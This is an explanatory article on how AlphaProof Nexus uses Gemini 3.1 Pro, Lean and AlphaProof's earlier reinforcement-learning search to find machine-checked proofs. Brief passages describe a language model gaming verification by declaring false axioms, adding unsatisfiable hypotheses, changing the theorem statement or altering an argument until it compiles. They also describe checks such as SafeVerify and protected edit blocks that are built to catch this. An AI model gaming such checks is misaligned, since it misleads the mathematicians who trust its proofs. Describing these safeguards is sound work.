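# How AlphaProof Nexus generates and checks Lean proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro

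## What AlphaProof Nexus is, and how Lean checks a proof

AlphaProof Nexus is a system that searches for mathematical proofs and checks them by computer. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it around Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text to write text, including mathematics and computer code. Gemini writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which theorems and proofs are code, and Lean's compiler checks that code and reports the steps that fail. An agent, a program that connects the two, repeatedly calls the model, applies the model's edits and sends back the results until the proof is complete or the budget runs out.

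Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) announced the system on 21 May 2026 in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They reported that it had settled 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, among other results. A revised preprint followed on 8 June, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper on 8 October. The team has put all its Lean proofs online. Outsiders can recompile them but cannot run the system that found them, as Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich points out in his expert comments in *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026).

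### Why a machine should check the proof

Language models write proofs that read well, but one wrong step invalidates a proof, and fluent prose doesn't show where that step is. Tsoukalas and colleagues start from this problem, noting that human experts must carefully validate any proof a model writes in ordinary mathematical English. Expert time is expensive, and a system that searches by making many attempts would need a lot of it. In one of the team's experiments, the simplest agent made 100 separate attempts at each problem. If those attempts had been in English, experts would have had to check 100 proofs per problem, many of them wrong.

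In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code had to be retracted by mid-November because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. That is a small share, but it counts only the errors that somebody has found. A compiler catches wrong signs that a tired reader can miss.

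Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* divides AI systems for research mathematics into two kinds. Informal systems write in natural language and depend on expert readers, while formal systems write in a language such as Lean, and a compiler checks each logical step. AlphaProof Nexus is a formal system. Readers need to know a little Lean to follow what it does, and they can learn enough from a very small theorem.

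### One theorem, four versions

If *a* and *b* are natural numbers and *a* ≤ *b*, then *a* ≤ *b* + 1. In Lean the statement looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem le_next (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : a ≤ b + 1 := by
  sorry
```

The top line loads a library. `le_next` is the theorem's name. The brackets introduce two natural numbers and a hypothesis, `h`, that *a* ≤ *b*. The claim comes after the colon following the brackets, and the proof comes after `:= by`. Here the proof is the word `sorry`, a placeholder that closes a goal without proving it. The file still compiles, and Lean only gives the warning `declaration uses 'sorry'`.

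With the cursor just before `sorry`, the editor displays the goal, which is the statement Lean still requires, together with everything available for proving it:

```
a b : ℕ
h : a ≤ b
⊢ a ≤ b + 1
```

The lines above the ⊢ sign list what the proof may use. The line with the sign holds what remains to prove.

To make progress on a goal one writes tactics, commands that each carry out a step of the proof. The tactic `exact` offers Lean a finished proof of the current goal. A careless writer might offer the hypothesis itself, by replacing `sorry` with `exact h`. That version does not compile, and a recent release of Lean prints this error:

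```
Type mismatch
  h
has type
  a ≤ b
but is expected to have type
  a ≤ b + 1
```

In Lean every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, so "`h` has type `a ≤ b`" means that `h` proves *a* ≤ *b*. The message therefore shows that the writer has a proof of one inequality but needs a proof of a slightly different one. Some messages even show that the goal is false. The tactic `decide` settles certain statements by computing whether they are true. In an example from Lean's reference manual, `decide` is tried on 1 ≠ 1, and Lean reports that the tactic has proved the proposition false. The writer then has to change the plan, because there is no point in trying another tactic on the same goal.

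What the failed attempt lacked was the fact that *b* ≤ *b* + 1. The next version brings it in as an intermediate claim, with the keyword `have`, and puts off proving it:

```lean
theorem le_next (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : a ≤ b + 1 := by
  have step : b ≤ b + 1 := by sorry
  exact Nat.le_trans h step
```

`Nat.le_trans` is an existing theorem that proves *x* ≤ *z* from *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*. Lean accepts the last line, and the only goal left is *b* ≤ *b* + 1, which is simpler than the original goal. A file like this, which states a theorem, proves part of it and marks the gaps with `sorry`, is a proof sketch. AlphaProof Nexus works on proof sketches nearly all the time, and it may go through a great many of them on a hard problem.

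To finish, one can prove the missing fact on its own and then cite it:

```lean
lemma self_le_next (b : ℕ) : b ≤ b + 1 := by
  exact Nat.le_succ b

theorem le_next (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : a ≤ b + 1 := by
  exact Nat.le_trans h (self_le_next b)
```

`self_le_next` is a helper lemma, a small theorem used only to prove a larger one. Helper lemmas let a writer split a long argument into pieces that Lean can check one at a time, and several parts of a proof can use the same lemma. A theorem this easy doesn't need one, since the tactic `omega`, which searches for proofs in simple integer arithmetic, would prove it alone.

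`Nat.le_trans` and `Nat.le_succ` come with Lean itself, but a proof of almost anything beyond school arithmetic needs Mathlib, the library imported in the file's top line. Volunteers began Mathlib in 2017, and by May 2025 it held more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions. It covers a good part of the university curriculum, but in a field where its coverage is thin, a proof has to build the basic objects first. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes cluster in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, and they attribute this partly to Mathlib's maturity in those areas.

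### The compiler and the kernel

Lean checks a proof using two parts of very different size, and the guarantee that the proof is correct depends on the smaller one. People often refer to both parts together as "the compiler", which is accurate enough for most purposes.

The larger part reads the file, fills in details the writer left out and runs the tactics. It produces a proof term, a single expression that records the entire proof with nothing left to search for. For `le_next`, the term is essentially `Nat.le_trans h (self_le_next b)`. The kernel then checks this term. The book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Here, the kernel looks up that `self_le_next b` has type *b* ≤ *b* + 1 and that `h` has type *a* ≤ *b*, and confirms that `Nat.le_trans` can combine the two proofs. It works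 out that the result has type *a* ≤ *b* + 1 and finds that this matches the theorem's statement, so Lean records the theorem as proved.

Because of this arrangement, it does not matter where a proof came from. A tactic may run to thousands of lines of code and contain mistakes, and a language model may have picked it for a bad reason. If the resulting term is wrong, the kernel should reject it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls the part that runs before the kernel "untrusted by design".

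The kernel is itself software, and a serious bug in it came to light in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement can be proved, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, because that version had an unrelated bug.

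The AlphaProof Nexus results predate the fix, but the bug is probably not a serious concern for them. It was reachable only through metaprogramming code that hands declarations straight to the kernel. Normally, an earlier part of Lean catches the faulty term before it reaches the kernel, so a proof made of ordinary tactics would not trigger the bug. The proofs are also public, so anyone with doubts can check them with one or more up-to-date kernels. Lean's manual lists four other kernels that now ship with the language.

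### Axioms, and what `sorry` leaves behind

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` is used in constructions that treat related objects as the same, such as counting hours on a clock, where 13 equals 1. The command `#print axioms le_next` lists the axioms that the theorem `le_next` depends on, including those that enter through the lemmas it cites. The list is empty for the finished version of `le_next`.

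For the version with the gap, the list contains `sorryAx`, the special axiom that `sorry` uses. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual, this axiom "can be used to prove anything". Even a file that states 2 = 5, with `sorry` as the proof, would compile with the same mild warning as before. So when a sketch compiles, Lean has confirmed only that the theorem would follow if all the gaps could be filled. A statement left unproved in one of those gaps may be false.

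The warning is also easy to miss. If `self_le_next` ended in `sorry`, Lean would attach the warning to that lemma, and the editor would mark `le_next` as proved because its own text has no gap. The list of axioms for `le_next` would still show that the proof is incomplete.

A writer can also declare new axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are consistent. An example in Lean's manual declares `False` as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 in one line. A language model told to produce a complete proof might do something similar, openly or indirectly, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. AlphaProof Nexus therefore doesn't rely on a successful compile, but uses a separate program, SafeVerify, to compare each finished proof with the original theorem and look for forbidden axioms.

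### A correct proof of the wrong statement

All these checks concern the step from a Lean statement to its proof. They do not touch the step before it, in which someone turns a mathematician's question into Lean. Xena gives a neat example, a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Set out in the same way as `le_next`, it amounts to this:

```lean
theorem fermat (x y z k : ℕ) (hk : 2 < k) : x^k + y^k ≠ z^k := by
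  sorry
```

This statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will never accept a proof of it, but the kernel will correctly accept a disproof of a line or two. A system trying to settle Fermat's Last Theorem from this file could therefore return a valid disproof of a different statement. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a typing error in `le_next` had turned the hypothesis into *a* < 0, Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, even 2 = 5, because no natural number satisfies that hypothesis.

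A mathematician who knows Lean spots the missing "positive" in the Fermat example at once, but mistakes in longer statements are harder to spot. One proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet have, and a mistake in any relevant definition could change what the final line means. Sometimes the Lean code has no mistake but does not state the paper's main theorem. Xena counts around 38 such cases among some 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

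In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a related complaint about proofs first written in prose. When an AI system translates such a proof into Lean, it can alter the argument until it compiles, and the result then provides no assurance about the prose proof. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The complaint doesn't affect the Lean theorem, since the kernel checked the Lean proof. It also applies little to AlphaProof Nexus, whose agents build the proof in Lean; mathematicians on the team wrote the prose versions of its main results afterwards. Readers therefore only need to compare the statement at the top of the Lean file with the intended mathematics. Researchers call a Lean statement that misses the intended meaning a misformalization, and SafeVerify cannot detect one because it takes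 the original statement as given.

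## AlphaProof, 2024 to 2025: a prover trained by reinforcement learning

AlphaProof Nexus takes its name and one of its optional tools from AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system that was a Lean prover for competition mathematics. Google DeepMind first announced AlphaProof on 25 July 2024. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that it had solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full design in *Nature* in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

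AlphaProof learned mostly from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding attempts that succeed. Its designers adapted the method from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The method needs a huge number of attempts and a reliable way to tell which ones succeeded. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, just as the rules of a board game determine who has won.

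### A proof as a one-player game

In AlphaProof's game, the position is the set of open goals with their hypotheses, as Lean displays them, and a move is a tactic. Lean runs the tactic, and the remaining goals form the next position. The player wins when no goals are left and loses when the computing budget runs out. For example, in the game for the theorem `le_next`, which derives *a* ≤ *b* + 1 from *a* ≤ *b*, the tactic `omega` wins in one move, while `exact h` is an illegal move because Lean rejects it.

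Lean lets the placeholder `sorry` stand in for any missing proof, so AlphaProof could have used it to close every goal immediately. To prevent this, the software around Lean rejected any tactic whose proof term contained `sorry`. After a successful search, the standard Lean command-line tool checked the whole proof again, and a separate command confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

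AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic, so a proof of five tactics in a row scored −5, and the scoring favoured short proofs. Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which need a proof. In that case only the longest branch counted towards the score, which Hubert and colleagues say encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty. Suppose a goal splits into two parts that need ten tactics between them. If each needs five, the score is −6, including the tactic that made the split. If one needs nine and the other needs one, the score is −10. Adding up all the tactics would give −11 in both cases, so the even split would have no advantage.

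AlphaProof could also try to disprove a statement. The software then replaced the goal with its negation, which AlphaProof tried to prove in the same way.

### The network

At each position, a neural network proposed tactics (the policy) and estimated how many more tactics the proof would need (the value). The network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its encoder processed the goal, its decoder generated six candidate tactics at a time, and a small component on top of the encoder produced the value.

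The team first trained the network to predict missing text in a collection of public code and mathematical writing, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, passing over it roughly 50 times. This taught the network what programs and mathematics generally look like, but not how to use Lean, because the team had excluded Lean code from the collection.

The next stage introduced Lean. From the human-written proofs in Mathlib, the team extracted about 300,000 pairs of a goal and the tactic a person had used on it, and the network learned to imitate those choices. The network also first learned to estimate difficulty at this stage, because a finished proof shows how many tactics remained at each point. The stage took only about 10 TPU days. A TPU is a chip that Google designs for AI, and a TPU day is one chip running for a day.

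### Eighty million problems

AlphaZero could practise by playing millions of games from the same opening position, but a prover needs new theorems, and people had written far too few in Lean. So the team used autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into Lean by machine.

The translator was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used those 50 as examples to generate reasoning for the rest, which produced about 7,000 training examples. The team then had the translator work on problems that already had a trusted Lean version. If AlphaProof, run with little compute, could prove that a new translation was equivalent to the trusted one, the team added the translation and its reasoning to the training set, which eventually grew to about 70,000 examples.

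The translator turned roughly 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. A large number must have been wrong, because on a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator was correct 60% of the time when given one attempt per problem. Its accuracy was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

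Mistranslations mattered much less for training than one might expect, because a bad translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero would be good practice in finding counterexamples. A misformalization does real damage only when someone wants the answer to the original question, as with the open problems DeepMind took up in 2026.

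### The training loop

In the main training loop, a program called the matchmaker chose a statement, decided at random whether the task was to prove or disprove it, and set a compute budget. Many copies of the prover, called actors, then searched for proofs in parallel. A third component, the learner, used their successful proofs and disproofs to update the network, and the actors continued with the updated version.

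The matchmaker concentrated on problems near the limit of the network's ability. New statements, and those that AlphaProof solved on some recent attempts but not others, had full weight in the selection. A statement still unsolved after eight attempts dropped to a tenth of that weight, and one proved twelve times in a row dropped to a thousandth. Disproved statements left the pool. The budget for an attempt started at 250 simulations, each of which is one trip down the search tree, and grew by 17% for each recent failure on the same problem, up to 16,000.

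The learner drew 90% of each training batch from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and 10% from Mathlib. It discarded failed attempts, so AlphaProof learned nothing from problems it never solved, however much computing time it used on them.

This phase took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Autoformalization had taken more, around 100,000 TPU days. The training greatly reduced the amount of search the network needed. With only 300 simulations per problem, the final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems, a rate earlier versions could not match even with far more simulations.

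### The tree search

With six suggestions at every position, the number of possible proofs grows very fast. AlphaProof organised them as a tree, with positions as the nodes and tactics as the branches. On each simulation it walked down from the original theorem, choosing one tactic at each position, until it reached a position it had not yet explored. There it asked the network for tactics and a value, then passed the value back up the path. At each position it took the tactic with the highest score under this rule, given here in slightly simplified notation:

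```
score = Q + c · P · √(visits to all tactics here) / (visits to this tactic + 1)

Q = 0.99^(n − 1)
```

Here *n* is the current estimate of how many tactics the proof still needs, including the one being considered. A tactic that finishes the proof has *n* = 1 and *Q* = 1, and longer routes have a lower *Q*. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for tactics the search has visited less often. *P* comes from the probability the network assigned to the tactic, and *c* is a factor that starts very small and grows with the number of visits.

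The settings in the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper show that *P* made little difference to this choice. The search raised the network's probability to the power 1/200, which turns 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.01 into 0.977. The network's probabilities mattered mainly earlier, when they determined which six tactics entered the tree.

For a tactic the search had not yet tried, *n* was the network's estimate for the current position plus a penalty of 32. The search therefore tended to follow a promising line for some time before trying untested alternatives.

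### A small tree worked by hand

An example theorem has two parts: if *a* ≤ *b*, then *a* ≤ *b* + 1, and there is a number *c* with *b* = *a* + *c*. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there exists".

```
a b : ℕ
h : a ≤ b
⊢ a ≤ b + 1 ∧ ∃ c, b = a + c
```

The example below uses AlphaProof's own discount of 0.99 and penalty of 32, but the network's estimates are invented. To keep the tree small, it assumes that at most two of the six suggestions pass Lean's check at each position. It also omits the exploration bonus, which is too small to change any of the choices this early in a search.

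Suppose the network estimates at the root that the proof needs 5 tactics, and suggests two first tactics. `constructor` splits an "and" statement into its halves, and `by_contra hn` starts a proof by contradiction. The search has tried neither, so both have *n* = 5 + 32 = 37 and *Q* = 0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.696. Suppose the search breaks the tie by choosing `constructor`.

This leaves two goals. The network estimates that *a* ≤ *b* + 1 needs 1 tactic and the existence claim needs 2. AlphaProof placed such goals under an AND node, a point in the tree where every branch needs a proof. The AND node passes up the estimate for the harder goal, 2. Adding 1 tactic for `constructor` itself gives *n* = 3 and *Q* = 0.99² ≈ 0.980. That is well above 0.696, so the next simulation selects `constructor` again.

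To choose a goal at an AND node, the search uses 1 − *Q* in place of *Q*, which favours the harder goal. The inequality scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the existence claim scores 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the search works on the existence claim. Starting with the harder goal avoids wasting time on the easier one if the harder one turns out to be impossible.

For the existence claim, the network suggests `use b` and `use b - a`, which each name a candidate for *c*. Both start with *n* = 2 + 32 = 34 and *Q* ≈ 0.718. If the search tries `use b` first, the new goal is *b* = *a* + *b*, which is false unless *a* is zero, and the network gives it a poor estimate of 34 more tactics. This result changes the values for `use b` to *n* = 35 and *Q* ≈ 0.711, so the untried `use b - a` is now slightly ahead. It also lowers the value of `constructor` at the root, but not enough for the search to switch to `by_contra`.

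On the next visit `use b - a` leaves the goal *b* = *a* + (*b* − *a*), and `omega` closes it. The AND node then has only one unproved goal, the inequality, which `omega` also closes. The whole tree looks like this:

```
a ≤ b + 1 ∧ ∃ c, b = a + c
├─ by_contra hn       not explored
└─ constructor        AND node
   ├─ a ≤ b + 1
   │  └─ omega        proved
   └─ ∃ c, b = a + c
      ├─ use b        leaves b = a + b
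      └─ use b - a    leaves b = a + (b - a)
         └─ omega     proved
```

The proof has four tactics, but its longest branch has three, so the score is −3. If this search had taken place during training, the learner would have received four examples:

| Goal | Tactic to imitate | Value to predict |
|---|---|---|
| `a ≤ b + 1 ∧ ∃ c, b = a + c` | `constructor` | −3 |
| `a ≤ b + 1` | `omega` | −1 |
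| `∃ c, b = a + c` | `use b - a` | −2 |
| `b = a + (b - a)` | `omega` | −1 |

The network would learn that its first estimate of 5 was too pessimistic. The learner would not train on the detour through `use b`, because it kept only the steps of the finished proof.

Real searches also used two features that are unnecessary in a tree this small. When several tactics led to the same position, AlphaProof merged them and kept one, favoring short tactics that ran quickly. It could also generate another six tactics with the network at a frequently visited position. With the published settings, this first happened after about 2,150 visits, so it mattered only in long searches.

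Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof also never committed to a move. A chess program has to choose a move before its opponent can reply, but a prover has no opponent, so it can keep the entire search tree and return to any branch until its search budget runs out.

### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search failed, AlphaProof could train further for that problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. In the main loop, an unsolved problem provides no training data. But easier variants of it may be solvable, and training on their proofs can make the network more likely to use the methods needed for the original.

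Gemini wrote most of the variants, guided by a collection of 791 examples, each pairing a Lean problem with a variant of it. Some variants were simpler or more general than the original, and others were possible lemmas or analogous problems. For a claim about all whole numbers, for instance, one variant might cover only even numbers and another might drop a hypothesis. A program added more by systematically changing the hypotheses and the goal. Promising variants then served as starting points for new ones, for up to 15 rounds. This process produced hundreds of thousands of distinct statements for each target problem.

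AlphaProof then ran its training loop again, starting from the fully trained network and training only on the target and its variants. It kept attempting the target and stopped once it had a proof.

The team tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems: miniF2F, from school competitions; formal-imo, with 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs; and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

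| Method and average compute per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with the least compute tested, AlphaProof solved far more of the Putnam problems than earlier provers. The best of those in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 5.3%. Increasing the compute a thousandfold, from 12 TPU hours to 500 TPU days, raised AlphaProof's score on past Olympiad problems by less than 15 percentage points.

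The gains also varied by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had worse practice material there, or the subject may be harder for this kind of search.

### The 2024 Olympiad

New contest problems were a cleaner test than old ones, whose solutions might have appeared in the pretraining text. The team stopped the main training and froze all settings before the organisers released the problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired that year's problem selection committee, agreed to mark the solutions by the official rules.

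| Problem | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it in 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof solved it in 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it in 2–3 days |

Each solution earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. That was the top of the silver range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. Gowers called a non-obvious construction in one of the solutions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

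A quarter of the points came from AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that combined a language model with a symbolic engine that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. It found the proof for Problem 4 by adding one point to the diagram. AlphaProof could not have sensibly attempted this problem because Mathlib then lacked much of the theory that Olympiad geometry needs, such as parts of the theory of incircles.

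Lean experts translated the five other problems by hand as soon as the organisers released them. Problem 5 took them more than a day. The judges had approved human translation because they cared mainly about whether the system could solve a formally stated problem. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve, so human translation probably did not determine the result.

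Another difficulty was that four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 2, for example, asks for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and a Lean theorem has to include those pairs before anyone can prove it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and the correct answer was among them for every one. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest problem.

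The clearest difference from the human contest is the time taken. Students had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof spent days training on variants of each problem it solved. Its score shows that it could find proofs of this difficulty, but not that it could do so under contest conditions.

The proofs are public. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a Lean forum thread, Wieser (2025) confirms that the proofs printed in *Nature* are essentially the ones the team released in 2024, minus the explanatory comments that people had added. In the same thread, a reader asks why a chart in the paper marks Problem 2 as unsolved when the paper also prints AlphaProof's proof of it. The chart probably shows a later benchmark run with a different version of the system. If so, AlphaProof could solve a problem in one run and miss it in another.

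AlphaProof's training did not reward readability, and its proofs tend to be compact and hard for people to follow. Its solution to an inequality from the 2020 Olympiad consists of two tactics. One applies a standard inequality between averages. The other is `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for nonlinear inequalities, which uses that result and four extra facts. AlphaProof's longer proofs pack many nested operations into a single line.

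### Limits, and what came next

The *Nature* paper says that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups, and it lists the days of computation per hard problem as something to improve.

They also pointed out that competition problems draw on a known, fixed stock of concepts, while research often requires new ones. AlphaProof could only search for a proof of a statement that somebody had already written down, and had no way to build a theory. In 2025 it was still an open question whether training on variants would work for research problems.

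By the time the paper came out, Google DeepMind had another system that did better than AlphaProof at the Olympiad. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) emphasized that it worked entirely in natural language, without experts translating the problems into Lean.

Lean provers also improved quickly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists several that followed AlphaProof. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. On the 2025 Putnam competition, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and both AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

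DeepMind kept using AlphaProof in a smaller role, as an optional tool in AlphaProof Nexus that Gemini 3.1 Pro can call to fill gaps in a proof sketch. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof's tree search alone on the nine Erdős problems that the new system had solved, it solved none.

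## How Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and revises a Lean file

In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro does the main work that a much smaller network and a tree search did in AlphaProof. It reads a whole Lean file, reasons in words about the mathematics, and can then change any part of the proof, rather than picking one tactic at a time.

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of the agent, labeled A to D. Agent A, the basic agent, uses only Gemini and the Lean compiler. Agent B can also call AlphaProof. Agent C instead adds an evolutionary search, in which many copies of the agent draw on a shared store of proof sketches. Agent D, the full-featured agent, has both additions. All four use the same core loop, which is easiest to follow in agent A.

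### The input file

The agent starts from a Lean file that states the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Suppose the theorem is that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. This is far easier than the system's real targets, but the file would have the same form:

```lean
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
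  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

`Finset.range n` stands for the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, so the sum runs over 1, 3, 5 and so on. The file has no import line because the system loads Mathlib automatically.

The lines that start with `--` are comments that mark the parts of the file Gemini may edit. The empty block at the top is for definitions and helper lemmas, and the lower block holds the proof. The theorem's statement is outside both blocks, so Gemini may not change it. Otherwise Gemini could make any theorem easy to prove by adding a hypothesis that no number satisfies. Because Lean ignores comments, the software also checks at the end of each episode that the target theorem has not changed.

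Another pair of markers, `EVOLVE-VALUE-START` and `EVOLVE-VALUE-END`, encloses a value that Gemini may change. This is useful when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the problem is to find the largest number that divides *n*³ − *n* for every whole number *n*. Gemini might start with 3, which always divides it, fail to prove that nothing larger does, and change the value to 6. Gemini can change the answer and the proof together, whereas at the 2024 Olympiad a separate step produced the candidate answers before AlphaProof started on the proofs.

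The full-featured agent's prompt also has a slot for background reading, where a mathematician could put, for example, the relevant part of a paper.

### One episode

An episode is a single conversation between Gemini and the software around it. The software sends a prompt containing the current file. Gemini reasons about the proof and requests an edit by giving the text to find in the file and its replacement. The software makes the change, compiles the new file and returns Lean's output. Gemini then chooses the next edit.

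An episode on `sum_odd` might go as follows, although Gemini would probably prove such an easy theorem without these mistakes. The plan is to use induction, which means proving the claim for 0 and then showing that if it holds for *k*, it also holds for *k* + 1. The first edit replaces `sorry` with this:

```lean
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_next, ih]
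```

The tactic `simp` simplifies expressions, which is enough to prove the case of 0. In the other case, `ih` is the assumption that the claim holds for *k*. The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal using known equations. Here it is meant to split the last term off the sum with a Mathlib theorem and then use `ih` to replace the remaining sum with *k*². But Mathlib has no theorem called `Finset.sum_range_next`, so Lean returns an error for that line.

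The theorem's real name is `Finset.sum_range_succ`. Gemini's second edit corrects the name and touches nothing else. The rewriting now works, and Lean returns a different error:

```
unsolved goals
case succ
k : ℕ
ih : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range k, (2 * i + 1) = k ^ 2
⊢ k ^ 2 + (2 * k + 1) = (k + 1) ^ 2
```

Only school algebra remains, so the third edit adds `ring`, a tactic that proves algebraic identities, on a new line under `rw`. The file now compiles without a `sorry`, and Gemini ends the episode by requesting no more edits.

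Hard problems need many more steps, and the full-featured agent may make up to 90 edits in an episode. Small edits also keep the cost down. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026), which describes a similar agent that Meta researchers built partly on agent A, reports that text a model writes can cost up to 100 times as much as text it rereads from a cache. If Gemini had to write out a file of several thousand lines to correct one name, most of the cost would come from copying unchanged text.

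### What the compiler's feedback adds

Without feedback, a model can only write a complete proof without knowing whether it compiles. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback helps on 100 problems from the Putnam competition. Claude Opus 4.5 tried the problems first in a series of independent attempts, and then in a loop that returned the compiler's errors after each attempt. The loop improved results more than anything else added to the agent. With independent attempts, the model hardly ever proved the most difficult theorems, however many times it tried.

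One reason may be that Lean's errors are much less varied than the proofs that cause them, as *Compile to Compress* (2026) argues for a prover trained to repair failed proofs. Thousands of faulty proofs may produce the same few kinds of error, and a model that can repair one of these proofs can often repair the others. The paper also found that local errors were often repairable, but deeper mistakes in the mathematics remained hard to fix. A wrong theorem name takes one edit, but if a proof depends on a false lemma, Lean may only report repeatedly that a tactic has failed, and the model has to work out that no tactic could succeed.

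Requena and colleagues found that the largest sources of error in their agent's proofs were misidentified or misused Mathlib theorems and tactics. Adding a Mathlib search tool helped, but less than feedback and notes did. Agent A has no such tool, so Gemini relies on what it learned about Mathlib in training, and the compiler reports its errors.

### When an episode ends

When Gemini stops editing, the software checks the file with SafeVerify. If the file passes and contains no `sorry`, the agent returns it as a finished proof. If the file passes but still contains `sorry`, the next episode starts from it, including any notes Gemini wrote in the comments. If the file fails, for instance because it doesn't compile or contains a forbidden axiom, the agent discards it and goes back to the sketch the episode started with.

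In plain words, the program for one prover subagent, a single running copy of this loop, is:

```
sketch = the input file

while sketch contains "sorry" and budget remains:
    draft = a copy of sketch
    start a new conversation with Gemini about draft

    while Gemini requests another edit:
        make the edit in draft
        compile draft
        send Lean's output to Gemini

    if draft passes the check:
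        sketch = draft

return sketch
```

If the budget runs out first, the last line returns a sketch that still has gaps, and the run has failed.

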